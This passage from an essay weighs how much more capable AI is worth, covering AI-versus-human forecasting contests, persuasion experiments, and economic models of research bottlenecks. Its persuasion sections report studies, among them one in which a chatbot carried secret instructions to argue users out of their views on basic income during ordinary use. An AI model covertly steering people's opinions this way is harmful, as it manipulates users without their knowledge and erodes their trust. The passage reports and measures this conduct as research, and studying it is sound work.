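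These figures are for one decision by one farmer. A forecaster who is worth 4 to each of a million farmers creates 4 million in value if she can serve them all cheaply. She only needs to be as good as existing forecasters and cheap enough to consult on decisions for which nobody would now hire one.

### Forecasting world events

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they think there are few real tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, in their view, much of the error is irreducible because it comes from chance, and people already perform almost as well as possible. They therefore make a testable prediction, quoted by Noahpinion, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

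The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that comes close to testing this. In early 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions about politics, economics, technology and other subjects. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. They competed against a team made up of the ten AI systems that had done best on a separate set of questions. The AI systems had an hour and a half for each question. To score the AI team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the AI team gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. For example, if the AI team said 50%, the professionals said 60% and the event happened, the AI team scores about −18.

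The AI team averaged −20.0 per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, which is far too close to zero to tell the teams apart. Even so, four of the ten individual professionals beat every individual AI system that season, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar with ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026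 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving, so the two sides have answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually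 match the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these objections are reasonable. They are much weaker against the Metaculus contest, where both teams answered the same questions and Metaculus chose the AI team by its results on other questions.

The prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with teams of trained people without clearly passing them. The 95% confidence interval for the AI team's score in spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which leaves little room for a large AI lead. But AI went from far behind to level in about a year, and we should expect parity both if the two teams have reached the limit and if AI is passing the human level as it improves. The AI team's score hardly changed between spring and summer, which is consistent with a limit, but one season is too short to show a plateau.

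The disagreements between the teams suggest that forecasts could still improve somewhat. Judging by the width of the spring confidence interval, the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points from question to question, roughly the difference between forecasting 60% and 50%. If both teams had extracted everything possible from the same public information, they would have given the same probabilities, so at least one of them must have missed something on some questions. This probably lowered its score only slightly. If one team had been perfect and the other had differed from it by that much, the perfect team would have won by only about 2 points per question. However, the teams could also have made the same mistakes, which would not show up in their disagreements.

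de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling. He works with Preseen, a company that builds them, and a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents. It still can't read some ordinary web pages, which developers can probably fix. In the Metaculus contest, this speed has so far produced a cheaper forecast of about the same quality, not a better one.

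The value of a professional-quality forecast depends on what its user already knows. Suppose a prediction market contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens. The price is in effect a forecast of 60%, and a trader makes money only by improving on it. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on questions that come from such markets. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This is one person's analysis, but it fits the idea that prices already reflect most of what good forecasters know. A charity deciding where to store emergency food usually has no market price to consult, so a cheap forecast of professional quality could be worth a lot to it.

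### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike the farmer, who can't change the weather, a campaigner who expects to lose an election can try to change voters' minds. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest as they did about forecasting.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

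| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing on full pay, and earned bonuses for doing well. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

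The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation when slowed, down from about 37 at full speed. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

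These experiments show that expert persuaders fell well short of the best possible result in a text conversation. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it thought and wrote. With the same number of words and the same time, it did no better than a well-coached person. The study tested models from 2025 and early 2026 and told them to rely on information, so more capable models may find better arguments.

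There is also a limit to how much better they could do. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. A perfect persuader would convert all of them, only about twice as many as the AI did. There could be more room for improvement on questions people feel more strongly about. For example, PsyPost describes trials in which a chatbot moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100 in about six minutes.

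The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating is a real action, but the result is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because £1 is very little money and someone who gives it to a children's charity may not feel that she has acted against her interests. The experiments are better evidence against the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

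Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers found no remaining effect on how much they gave.

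### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these studies had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it, as in much of the evidence that compares AI with political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign can't make people who don't want to discuss politics talk to a chatbot, although it can show them an advertisement.

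In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. Participants had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

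The researchers asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, a change they could not distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

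One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely made the covert argument. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they added features to the chatbot that encouraged people to discuss economics. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned.

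The persuasive messages were also weak when people did receive them. The secret instructions increased the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the observed effect. The passages that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

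A more capable chatbot might write a more persuasive 54 words. It could also argue more often or at greater length, but users would probably notice. Even with the restrained instructions, participants rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment tested a change of instructions, and training a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

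These results allow a rough estimate of how many votes better persuasion could win. Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is holding a referendum, and 5,000 of them are willing to have an open conversation with a campaign's chatbot. If each conversation raises the chance of a yes vote by 21 percentage points, the campaign gains 1,050 votes. If the conversations take place months earlier and only a seventh of the effect lasts, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it gains about 150, which could decide a very close vote. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would gain about 300, and so would the original chatbot if twice as many people talked to it. A perfect persuader whose effects never faded could gain at most 5,000 votes, because the other 95,000 voters would never talk to it.

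## Bottlenecks: when other inputs limit the result

A campaign's chatbot can't persuade voters who never talk to it, even with better arguments, so its bottleneck is access to voters. Amodei lists five factors that can limit results in this way, however intelligent an AI becomes.

One bottleneck is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Suppose developing a treatment takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, with two months of thinking before each. The project takes 80 months. An AI that thinks instantly cuts this to 60, and more intelligence can't shorten it further unless the AI finds a way to run fewer or faster experiments.

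Another bottleneck is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also lists intrinsic complexity, such as the chaos that limits weather forecasts, and constraints from people, including laws, habits and governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their benefits. His last bottleneck is physical law, which limits how fast anything can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

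Amodei expects AI to get round most of these factors over time, though not physical laws. An AI could replace slow animal experiments, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help to make clinical trials faster and cheaper. He thinks ingenuity has often been scarcer than experiments. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This delay was probably less avoidable than it looks in hindsight, because bacteria have many other peculiar mechanisms and nobody knew which would be useful.

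### Speeding up part of a job

Amodei's list contains no estimate of how much each factor matters. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, is a good starting point. Suppose a program runs for 90 seconds and spends 30 of them on arithmetic. A processor that does arithmetic ten times as fast cuts the total to 63 seconds, so the program runs 1.43 times as fast. An infinitely fast processor cuts it to 60 seconds, or 1.5 times as fast, so the first tenfold improvement provides most of the possible gain.

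Benjamin Jones applies a more general version of this rule to research. In his model, some outcome, such as survival from a type of cancer, improves as researchers carry out many tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. If r is the output of a task, the output of the whole research process is a generalised mean:

R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The lower θ is, the stronger the bottlenecks. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises to a million. If θ = 1, R is the ordinary average and rises to about 500,000. If θ = 0, R is the geometric mean and rises to 1,000. If θ = −1, R is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and rises only to about 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches the smaller of the two outputs, which is still 1.

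If each unit of a task costs c, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets the largest R by spending on each task in proportion to c^b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). R is then proportional to (average of c^b)^(−1/b). With θ = −1, b is ½. If one task becomes 100 times cheaper, then relative to the other tasks, the laboratory spends a tenth as much on it as before and gets ten times as much of it.

Let s be the share of the budget that goes to machines. Because spending is proportional to c^b, s is also the machines' share of the average in that formula. If machines become λ times as productive, their cost per unit falls by a factor of λ, and their part of the average shrinks from s to sλ^(−b). The people's part stays at 1 − s. The rate of progress therefore rises by a factor of

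(1 − s + sλ^(−b))^(−1/b)

Jones sets s at about a third, because labour accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. With θ = −1, progress is 1.68 times as fast if machines become ten times as productive, 2.04 times as fast if they become a hundred times as productive, and 2.25 times as fast if they become infinitely productive.

The figure of 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5. Infinitely productive machines finish their part of the work immediately, which makes the whole 1.5 times as fast, as in the program example. The laboratory can then spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work.

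In this model, the marginal return to intelligence depends on s, the machines' share of the budget. When machines become 1% more productive, the rate of progress rises by s per cent, which is about 0.33% at first. After a hundredfold improvement, machines take only about 5% of the budget, so another 1% adds about 0.05%.

The limit for AI alone is below 2.25, because laboratories also spend money on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other machines don't improve, even infinitely productive AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

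In Jones's formula, only output per dollar matters, so an infinitely intelligent machine has the same effect as an ordinary one that works for free. The formula also holds the list of tasks fixed, so it doesn't cover a researcher who changes that list by realising that half of the planned experiments are unnecessary.

The speed-up also applies only at first. Suppose a battery has a capacity of 100 units, engineers add 10 units a year, and AI raises that to 22.5. Capacity at first grows by 22.5% a year instead of 10%, but by the time it reaches 225 units, adding 22.5 a year is only 10% growth. If each unit also becomes harder to add, growth slows sooner. Jones thinks the evidence on economic growth and on computer chips points to this kind of slowdown.

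### When AI takes over more of the work

The calculation so far assumes that people keep all the tasks they now do. If AI takes over some of them, the limit rises, because with infinitely productive machines only the tasks people keep still cost anything. If people keep a fraction h of their current tasks, the limit is (h(1 − s))^(−1/b). For example, if AI takes over half of their current tasks, the limit is (½ × ⅔)^(−2), or 9.

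The table applies Jones's formula for both changes together. It assumes that θ = −1, that machines now do half of all research tasks for a third of the money, and that they are as good on average at the tasks they take over as at the ones they already do.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
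|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Returns diminish almost immediately in the top row, but in the bottom row machines that are ten times as productive always make progress ten times as fast. However good the machines are, they can't speed up progress tenfold unless they take over about 53% of the human tasks. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. If more than half of human research tasks require somebody to be in a laboratory, even Amodei's millions of geniuses in a data centre could not speed up research tenfold.

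The right-hand column assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including equipment such as microscopes. Suppose that half of the present spending on machines goes to equipment that AI can't improve. With infinitely productive AI, the limits of 4, 9 and 225 then fall to 2.25, 4 and 18. Even if AI takes over every human task, progress can be at most 36 times as fast. Equipment becomes the main constraint once people no longer do most of the work.

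These limits should differ greatly between fields. Almost all the work in pure mathematics and software design is thinking, so Jones expects that superintelligence could speed up those fields enormously. He expects a much smaller speedup in drug development and particle physics. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his expectation for mathematics.

In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) compares research to opening doors along a corridor without knowing what is behind them. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, in effect labelled many of the doors by suggesting ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. But a list of promising materials is usually the beginning of a research project, because somebody still has to make the material, test it and find a use for it.

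### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The numbers above depend on θ. The next table shows how the speed-up changes with θ if machines receive a third of the spending and take over no new tasks.

| θ | Machines 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| minus infinity (strict bottlenecks) | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| −½ | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| −0.1 | 3.8 | 86 |
| 0 | 4.6 | no limit |

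With strict bottlenecks, the only gain comes from the money the laboratory saves on machines and spends on people. As θ approaches 0, the limit disappears, but a hundredfold improvement still speeds up progress less than fivefold. How quickly returns diminish therefore matters more than whether there is a limit in theory.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using how the success of research teams varied with their members. It was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a team's weaker members have a large influence on the result. When θ is −1, the team's result is the harmonic mean of its members' scores. If one researcher would score 10 and another 2, that mean is 3.3, well below the ordinary average of 6.

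Jones acknowledges that this study varies the people and not the machines. This is a serious weakness because co-authors often share tasks, and a careless one can introduce mistakes anywhere in a paper, whereas a slow machine delays only its own step. Differences between team members are also tiny compared with a hundredfold or infinite improvement, so the estimate may not apply to superintelligence.

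Economists have estimated a similar quantity for machines, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. A value of θ corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the American economy. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses 0.6, from the middle of the range for American manufacturing. Together, these figures imply a θ between −1.5 and about −0.67.

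The rough agreement between these estimates is reassuring, but they cover ordinary production with ordinary machines, and they would change if firms automated more tasks. The remaining uncertainty matters little if AI takes over no human tasks, because the limit on the speed-up is then between 2.0 and 2.8. But if infinitely productive AI takes over 90% of those tasks, the limit could be anywhere from about 90 to 870.

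Jones also offers an informal argument. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much, which he takes as a strong sign that θ is low. But weak bottlenecks would give the same result if such calculations were a small part of the work. A lifetime is very roughly 25 million minutes. If θ were 0 and economists had spent 1% of their budgets on these calculations, making them 25 million times faster would speed up progress by only about 19%. The example is more convincing for fields in which calculation used to take up much of the researchers' time.

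### Thinking and physical work

Kording and Marinescu divide the whole economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything else. Surgery and teaching in a classroom are physical in this sense. They take a lot of thought, but somebody has to be there. If P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

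Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is another generalised mean, with ρ in place of θ and a weight τ on the physical sector. The elasticity of 0.6 makes ρ about −0.67. If ρ is negative and P stays fixed, total output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × P as intelligence increases, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. For example, AI could keep improving teaching materials, but beyond some point this would hardly help children who also need a teacher and a working classroom.

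The level at which output stops rising depends on τ. Suppose P, I and Y all start at 1. With τ = 0.2, the value Kording and Marinescu use in their main simulation, unlimited intelligence raises output about elevenfold. They also try 0.35, which gives a 4.8-fold increase, and 0.1, which gives about a 32-fold increase. They chose these weights for illustration. Nobody has directly measured how easily thinking can replace physical work, so they borrowed ρ from manufacturing. Their model therefore explains well why returns could diminish, but it is poor evidence of the point at which that happens.

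The paper is mainly about wages. In the model, workers whose intelligence tasks AI takes over move to the physical sector. More and cheaper thinking makes physical work more valuable, which raises wages, but the extra workers share the same buildings and equipment, which lowers wages. With a fixed amount of AI, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

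Wages do not fall if the amount of AI grows quickly enough. They rise throughout a five-year period of automation and eventually level off if AI capital doubles every six months, or even every two years. Twice as much physical capital also raises peak wages. If thinking can easily replace physical work, output rises further but wages do worse as automation nears completion. So some of the conditions that make superintelligence most valuable to the economy also put workers most at risk.

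Much depends on Kording and Marinescu's assumption that robots will not replace physical workers on a large scale. They report that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. By contrast, the price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. If machines could do all physical work too, wages in the model would fall to zero, though Kording and Marinescu think this is unlikely.

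They also point to earlier computers as evidence of saturation. The price of computing roughly halved every two years, but information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. But those computers became enormously better at a limited set of tasks, mostly calculation and record-keeping, as in the top row of Jones's table, whereas a superintelligence could do nearly all the thinking.

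### Can intelligence remove its own bottlenecks?

These models treat the share of tasks that are automated as separate from how intelligent the machines are. But a more intelligent machine can probably do more tasks, and could also design robots or replace experiments with computation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about bottlenecks largely explains why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote an optimist who expects automated AI engineers to quickly solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

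Amodei's readers raised the same objection to his more moderate forecast. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could confidently rule out speeding up or avoiding most of his bottlenecks. Another thought humanlike robots could carry out real experiments at least ten times as fast as people.

History supports part of this objection. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while workers and machines improved as they actually did. By 2023, businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Since most of that growth came from automating more tasks, it would be strange to assume that the share of automated tasks will now stay fixed. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used an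 AI research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

Bottlenecks also attract investment, since people will pay most for the scarcest input. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from data. When the tasks depend on each other, investors in the model put more capital into those with little data, and automation keeps rising.

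In Jones's analysis, equipment that AI couldn't improve limited the speed-up to a factor of 18, even with infinitely productive AI doing 90% of the human tasks. If robots and better designs make that equipment ten times as productive, the limit rises to about 70. If AI also takes over the last tenth of the human tasks, the limit rises to 360.

But removing a bottleneck takes time. A better robot helps only after factories have produced it in large numbers, and only a reliable computation can replace an experiment. AlphaFold saves biologists many experiments because it learned from protein structures that earlier biologists spent decades measuring. Suppose an AI designs a simulation that could replace five-year drug trials, and regulators want to compare its predictions with three real trials first. Even if all three trials run at the same time, no patient gets a drug sooner during those five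 years. After that, every new drug could arrive up to five years earlier. How much the simulation helps patients therefore depends on the period measured, from almost nothing over two years to possibly a great deal over twenty.

Some bottlenecks could last because people want to keep them. For example, a country may require a human judge to sentence offenders, no matter how well an AI could do it. Voters and officials decide whether to change that law, and better reasoning may not persuade them.

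The objection does show that 2.25 is a poor forecast of what superintelligence would do for research, because that figure assumes AI takes over no further human tasks. A superintelligence would take over most of the thinking, so the lower rows of Jones's table are more relevant. In those rows, the limit depends mainly on equipment, experiments and whatever work people keep for themselves.

Economists with very different forecasts agree on much of this and disagree mainly about how quickly AI can take over the last tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", his term for the tasks that hold back the rest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation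 advances fast enough. In their model, a richer economy funds more research, whereas Benjamin Jones holds the research budget fixed. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Charles Jones's argument sensible but expects automation to happen earlier.

### The second averaging

Faster research in one field doesn't make the whole economy grow equally fast. Benjamin Jones points out that an economy combines the products of many fields, so bottlenecks limit the result a second time. He calls this "double averaging down". The economist William Baumol described the cause in the 1960s. When some industries become much more productive than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending.

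Suppose half of an economy's spending goes to industries where AI raises productivity growth from 1% to 10% a year, and the other half goes to industries that stay at 1%. With θ = −1, total productivity grows by 5.4% in the first year. After 50 years, the fast industries are 117 times as productive as at the start, but they receive only about a tenth of spending, so total productivity grows by 1.9% a year. Over the whole period, total productivity rises 5.3-fold, compared with 1.6-fold without AI.

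Health has similar bottlenecks. Suppose a person faces three deadly diseases, each with a 1% chance of killing her in any year. She can expect to live about 33 more years. Completely curing one of the diseases raises this only to 50 years, because the other two can still kill her. To live several times as long, she needs cures for all three.

New ideas also have to reach customers through firms. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Fort and co-authors, who find that the returns to research spending have not fallen, but that other trends have slowed the growth of all firms, whatever ideas they have. If so, the supply of ideas may not have been the main constraint, and millions of AI researchers would not automatically cause a boom.

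AI that also did the work of production would avoid much of this problem. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

The weak links that limit AI's benefits also make it easier to do harm with AI. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering may do little for a bank whose other work still depends on people, but a criminal could use it to break into the bank's computers and stop that other work. Charles Jones therefore warns that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward.

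## Research: what better choices of experiment save

Benjamin Jones's formulas take the list of research tasks as given, so they leave out the possibility that a more intelligent scientist could skip experiments that would fail. The success rate limits how much this can save. If one experiment in ten succeeds, a scientist who can't tell in advance which ones will work needs ten attempts on average to get a success. A scientist who could always tell would need only one, which saves nine attempts in ten but doesn't make the remaining attempt any faster.

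Improving the success rate saves the most attempts when the rate is low. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the average number of attempts needed for one success from ten to five, and raising it to 50% cuts it to two. Going from 50% to 100% saves only one more attempt.

The limit also applies to each step of a longer project. Suppose a discovery needs three successes, each building on the one before, and every experiment takes a year. If one experiment in ten succeeds, a scientist who runs one at a time needs 30 years on average. Choosing a successful experiment every time would cut this to three years, the minimum for three experiments in sequence.

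### Drug trials

By most estimates, about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the trials take most of a decade. Suppose companies start trials of 500 drugs a year, 50 of them eventually succeed, and a successful drug spends eight years in trials. If, starting today, a superintelligence could pick only the drugs that would succeed, approvals would stay at 50 a year for the next eight years, because companies have already chosen the drugs now in trials. After that, companies could get the same 50 approvals a year by testing 50 new drugs instead of 500, or up to 500 approvals by still testing 500. But choosing better doesn't create good candidates, so to reach 500, chemists would also have to supply ten times as many of them.

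The saving in money would be less than tenfold, because most failed drugs drop out before the largest and most expensive trial. If a success costs $200 million and an average failure costs $50 million, each approval now costs $650 million, including the nine failures. Testing only the drugs that will succeed would cut that to $200 million.

Choosing better drug candidates saves patients more time when companies can test fewer at once. For a common disease, several companies may already be testing ten drugs side by side. If one of them works, it arrives after eight years whether or not the other nine are in trials, so better choice saves patients no time. For a rare disease, there may be money to test only one drug at a time. If each failure takes three years and an average of nine drugs fail before one works, the first success arrives after 35 years on average. Perfect choice would cut this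 to eight years, saving patients 27 years.

### A model of search

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to researchers with different amounts of skill. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. In the model, a researcher repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r would turn out to be productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. The chance that a given test is productive is therefore

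π = β + (1 − β)r

Replacing a low-skill researcher with a high-skill one speeds up the search by the ratio of their values of π. As r, the share of hypotheses that are productive, approaches zero, the speed-up approaches β(high)/β(low). Luuk gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a perfect chooser a β of 1, so perfect choice can make the search at most ten times as fast. The search is 6.9 times as fast if one in twenty hypotheses is productive, but only 1.8 times as fast if half are, because random picks then often succeed.

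The ceiling of ten comes from setting β to 0.1 for ordinary researchers, and nobody has measured β for real scientists. With a β of 0.009, which Luuk also tries, the ceiling for a perfect chooser rises to 111. Luuk says the ceiling doesn't depend on the difficulty of the problem, but this holds only if β stays the same on hard problems. On a problem where people almost never identify the best next step and a machine identifies it half the time, the ratio could be in the hundreds. For a perfect chooser, we don't need to know β, because the speed-up is 1/π, where π is the success rate that researchers now achieve. If one drug in ten succeeds, better choices can speed up the work by at most a factor of ten.

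Luuk then simulated the search. Each simulated world has 100 real hypotheses, some of which become testable only after the researcher has confirmed others. Most worlds also contain duds, which can never lead to an improvement. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that the researcher takes to make every improvement that can be found. A test takes 1 unit of time in every row except the last, where it takes 100.

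| Setting | Ordinary chooser | Perfect chooser | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no duds | 22.0 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| 70% already known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 10% already known, nine duds per real hypothesis, digital | 90.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 10% already known, nine duds per real hypothesis, physical | 8,753 | 902 | 9.7 |

Adding duds to the first setting means the ordinary chooser takes more than four times as long, but the perfect chooser's time hardly changes. The speed-up grows because the ordinary chooser wastes more tests. So progress might still be slow even if a superintelligence would be much faster than people.

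The perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, though both figures amount to about nine tests. The gap comes almost entirely from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long, so the simulation shows how slow tests delay research but isn't evidence of how slow they are. In a real case that Luuk notes, physicists correctly predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only 48 years later, in 2012.

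### What a good researcher does besides choosing

The figure of 902 is a minimum only for a researcher who runs one test at a time and cannot change the tests. An agronomist might want to know whether a new fertiliser, deeper planting and extra watering each raise crop yield. If all three do, Luuk's perfect chooser confirms them in three seasons. The agronomist could instead plant eight plots, one for each combination of the three, and get all the answers in one season. The perfect chooser wastes no tests in this example and still takes three times as long, which counts against Luuk's argument that more informative tests would add little because the chooser already wastes almost none.

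The perfect chooser also waits for results it could already predict. If it knows which nine hypotheses are right, it could in principle start all nine tests at once and finish in about 100 units of time. Some tests can't start early, since a company can't give patients a drug it hasn't yet made. But a scientist who is 90% sure how an experiment will turn out can often begin the next one without waiting, and will have to discard that work only one time in ten. Better prediction can therefore save time by letting experiments overlap, as well as by avoiding failed ones.

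Running tests in parallel can also make intelligence less valuable. If one test in ten succeeds, a laboratory that runs ten at a time has a 65% chance of at least one success in each round. It needs about 1.5 rounds per success, while a perfect chooser needs one, so the three-step project takes 4.6 years instead of three. The laboratory also runs about 15 experiments per step instead of one, so the better option depends on whether the extra experiments cost more than good judgement. Luuk replies that parallel tests don't shorten the wait for any single decisive result, which is correct for an eight-year drug trial.

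Researchers may also be able to replace some tests with computation. As with the simulated drug trials discussed earlier, this saves time only after somebody has checked the method. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out this later saving. Suppose checking a new simulator takes three physical tests, or 300 units. The simulator then replaces eight of the project's nine tests, at one unit each, and the researcher does the last one physically. The project takes 408 units instead of 902, and the next project takes 108 because the simulator already exists. This example doesn't show whether anyone could build such a simulator for human bodies, which is probably the most important question for medicine.

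### Better ideas or more of them

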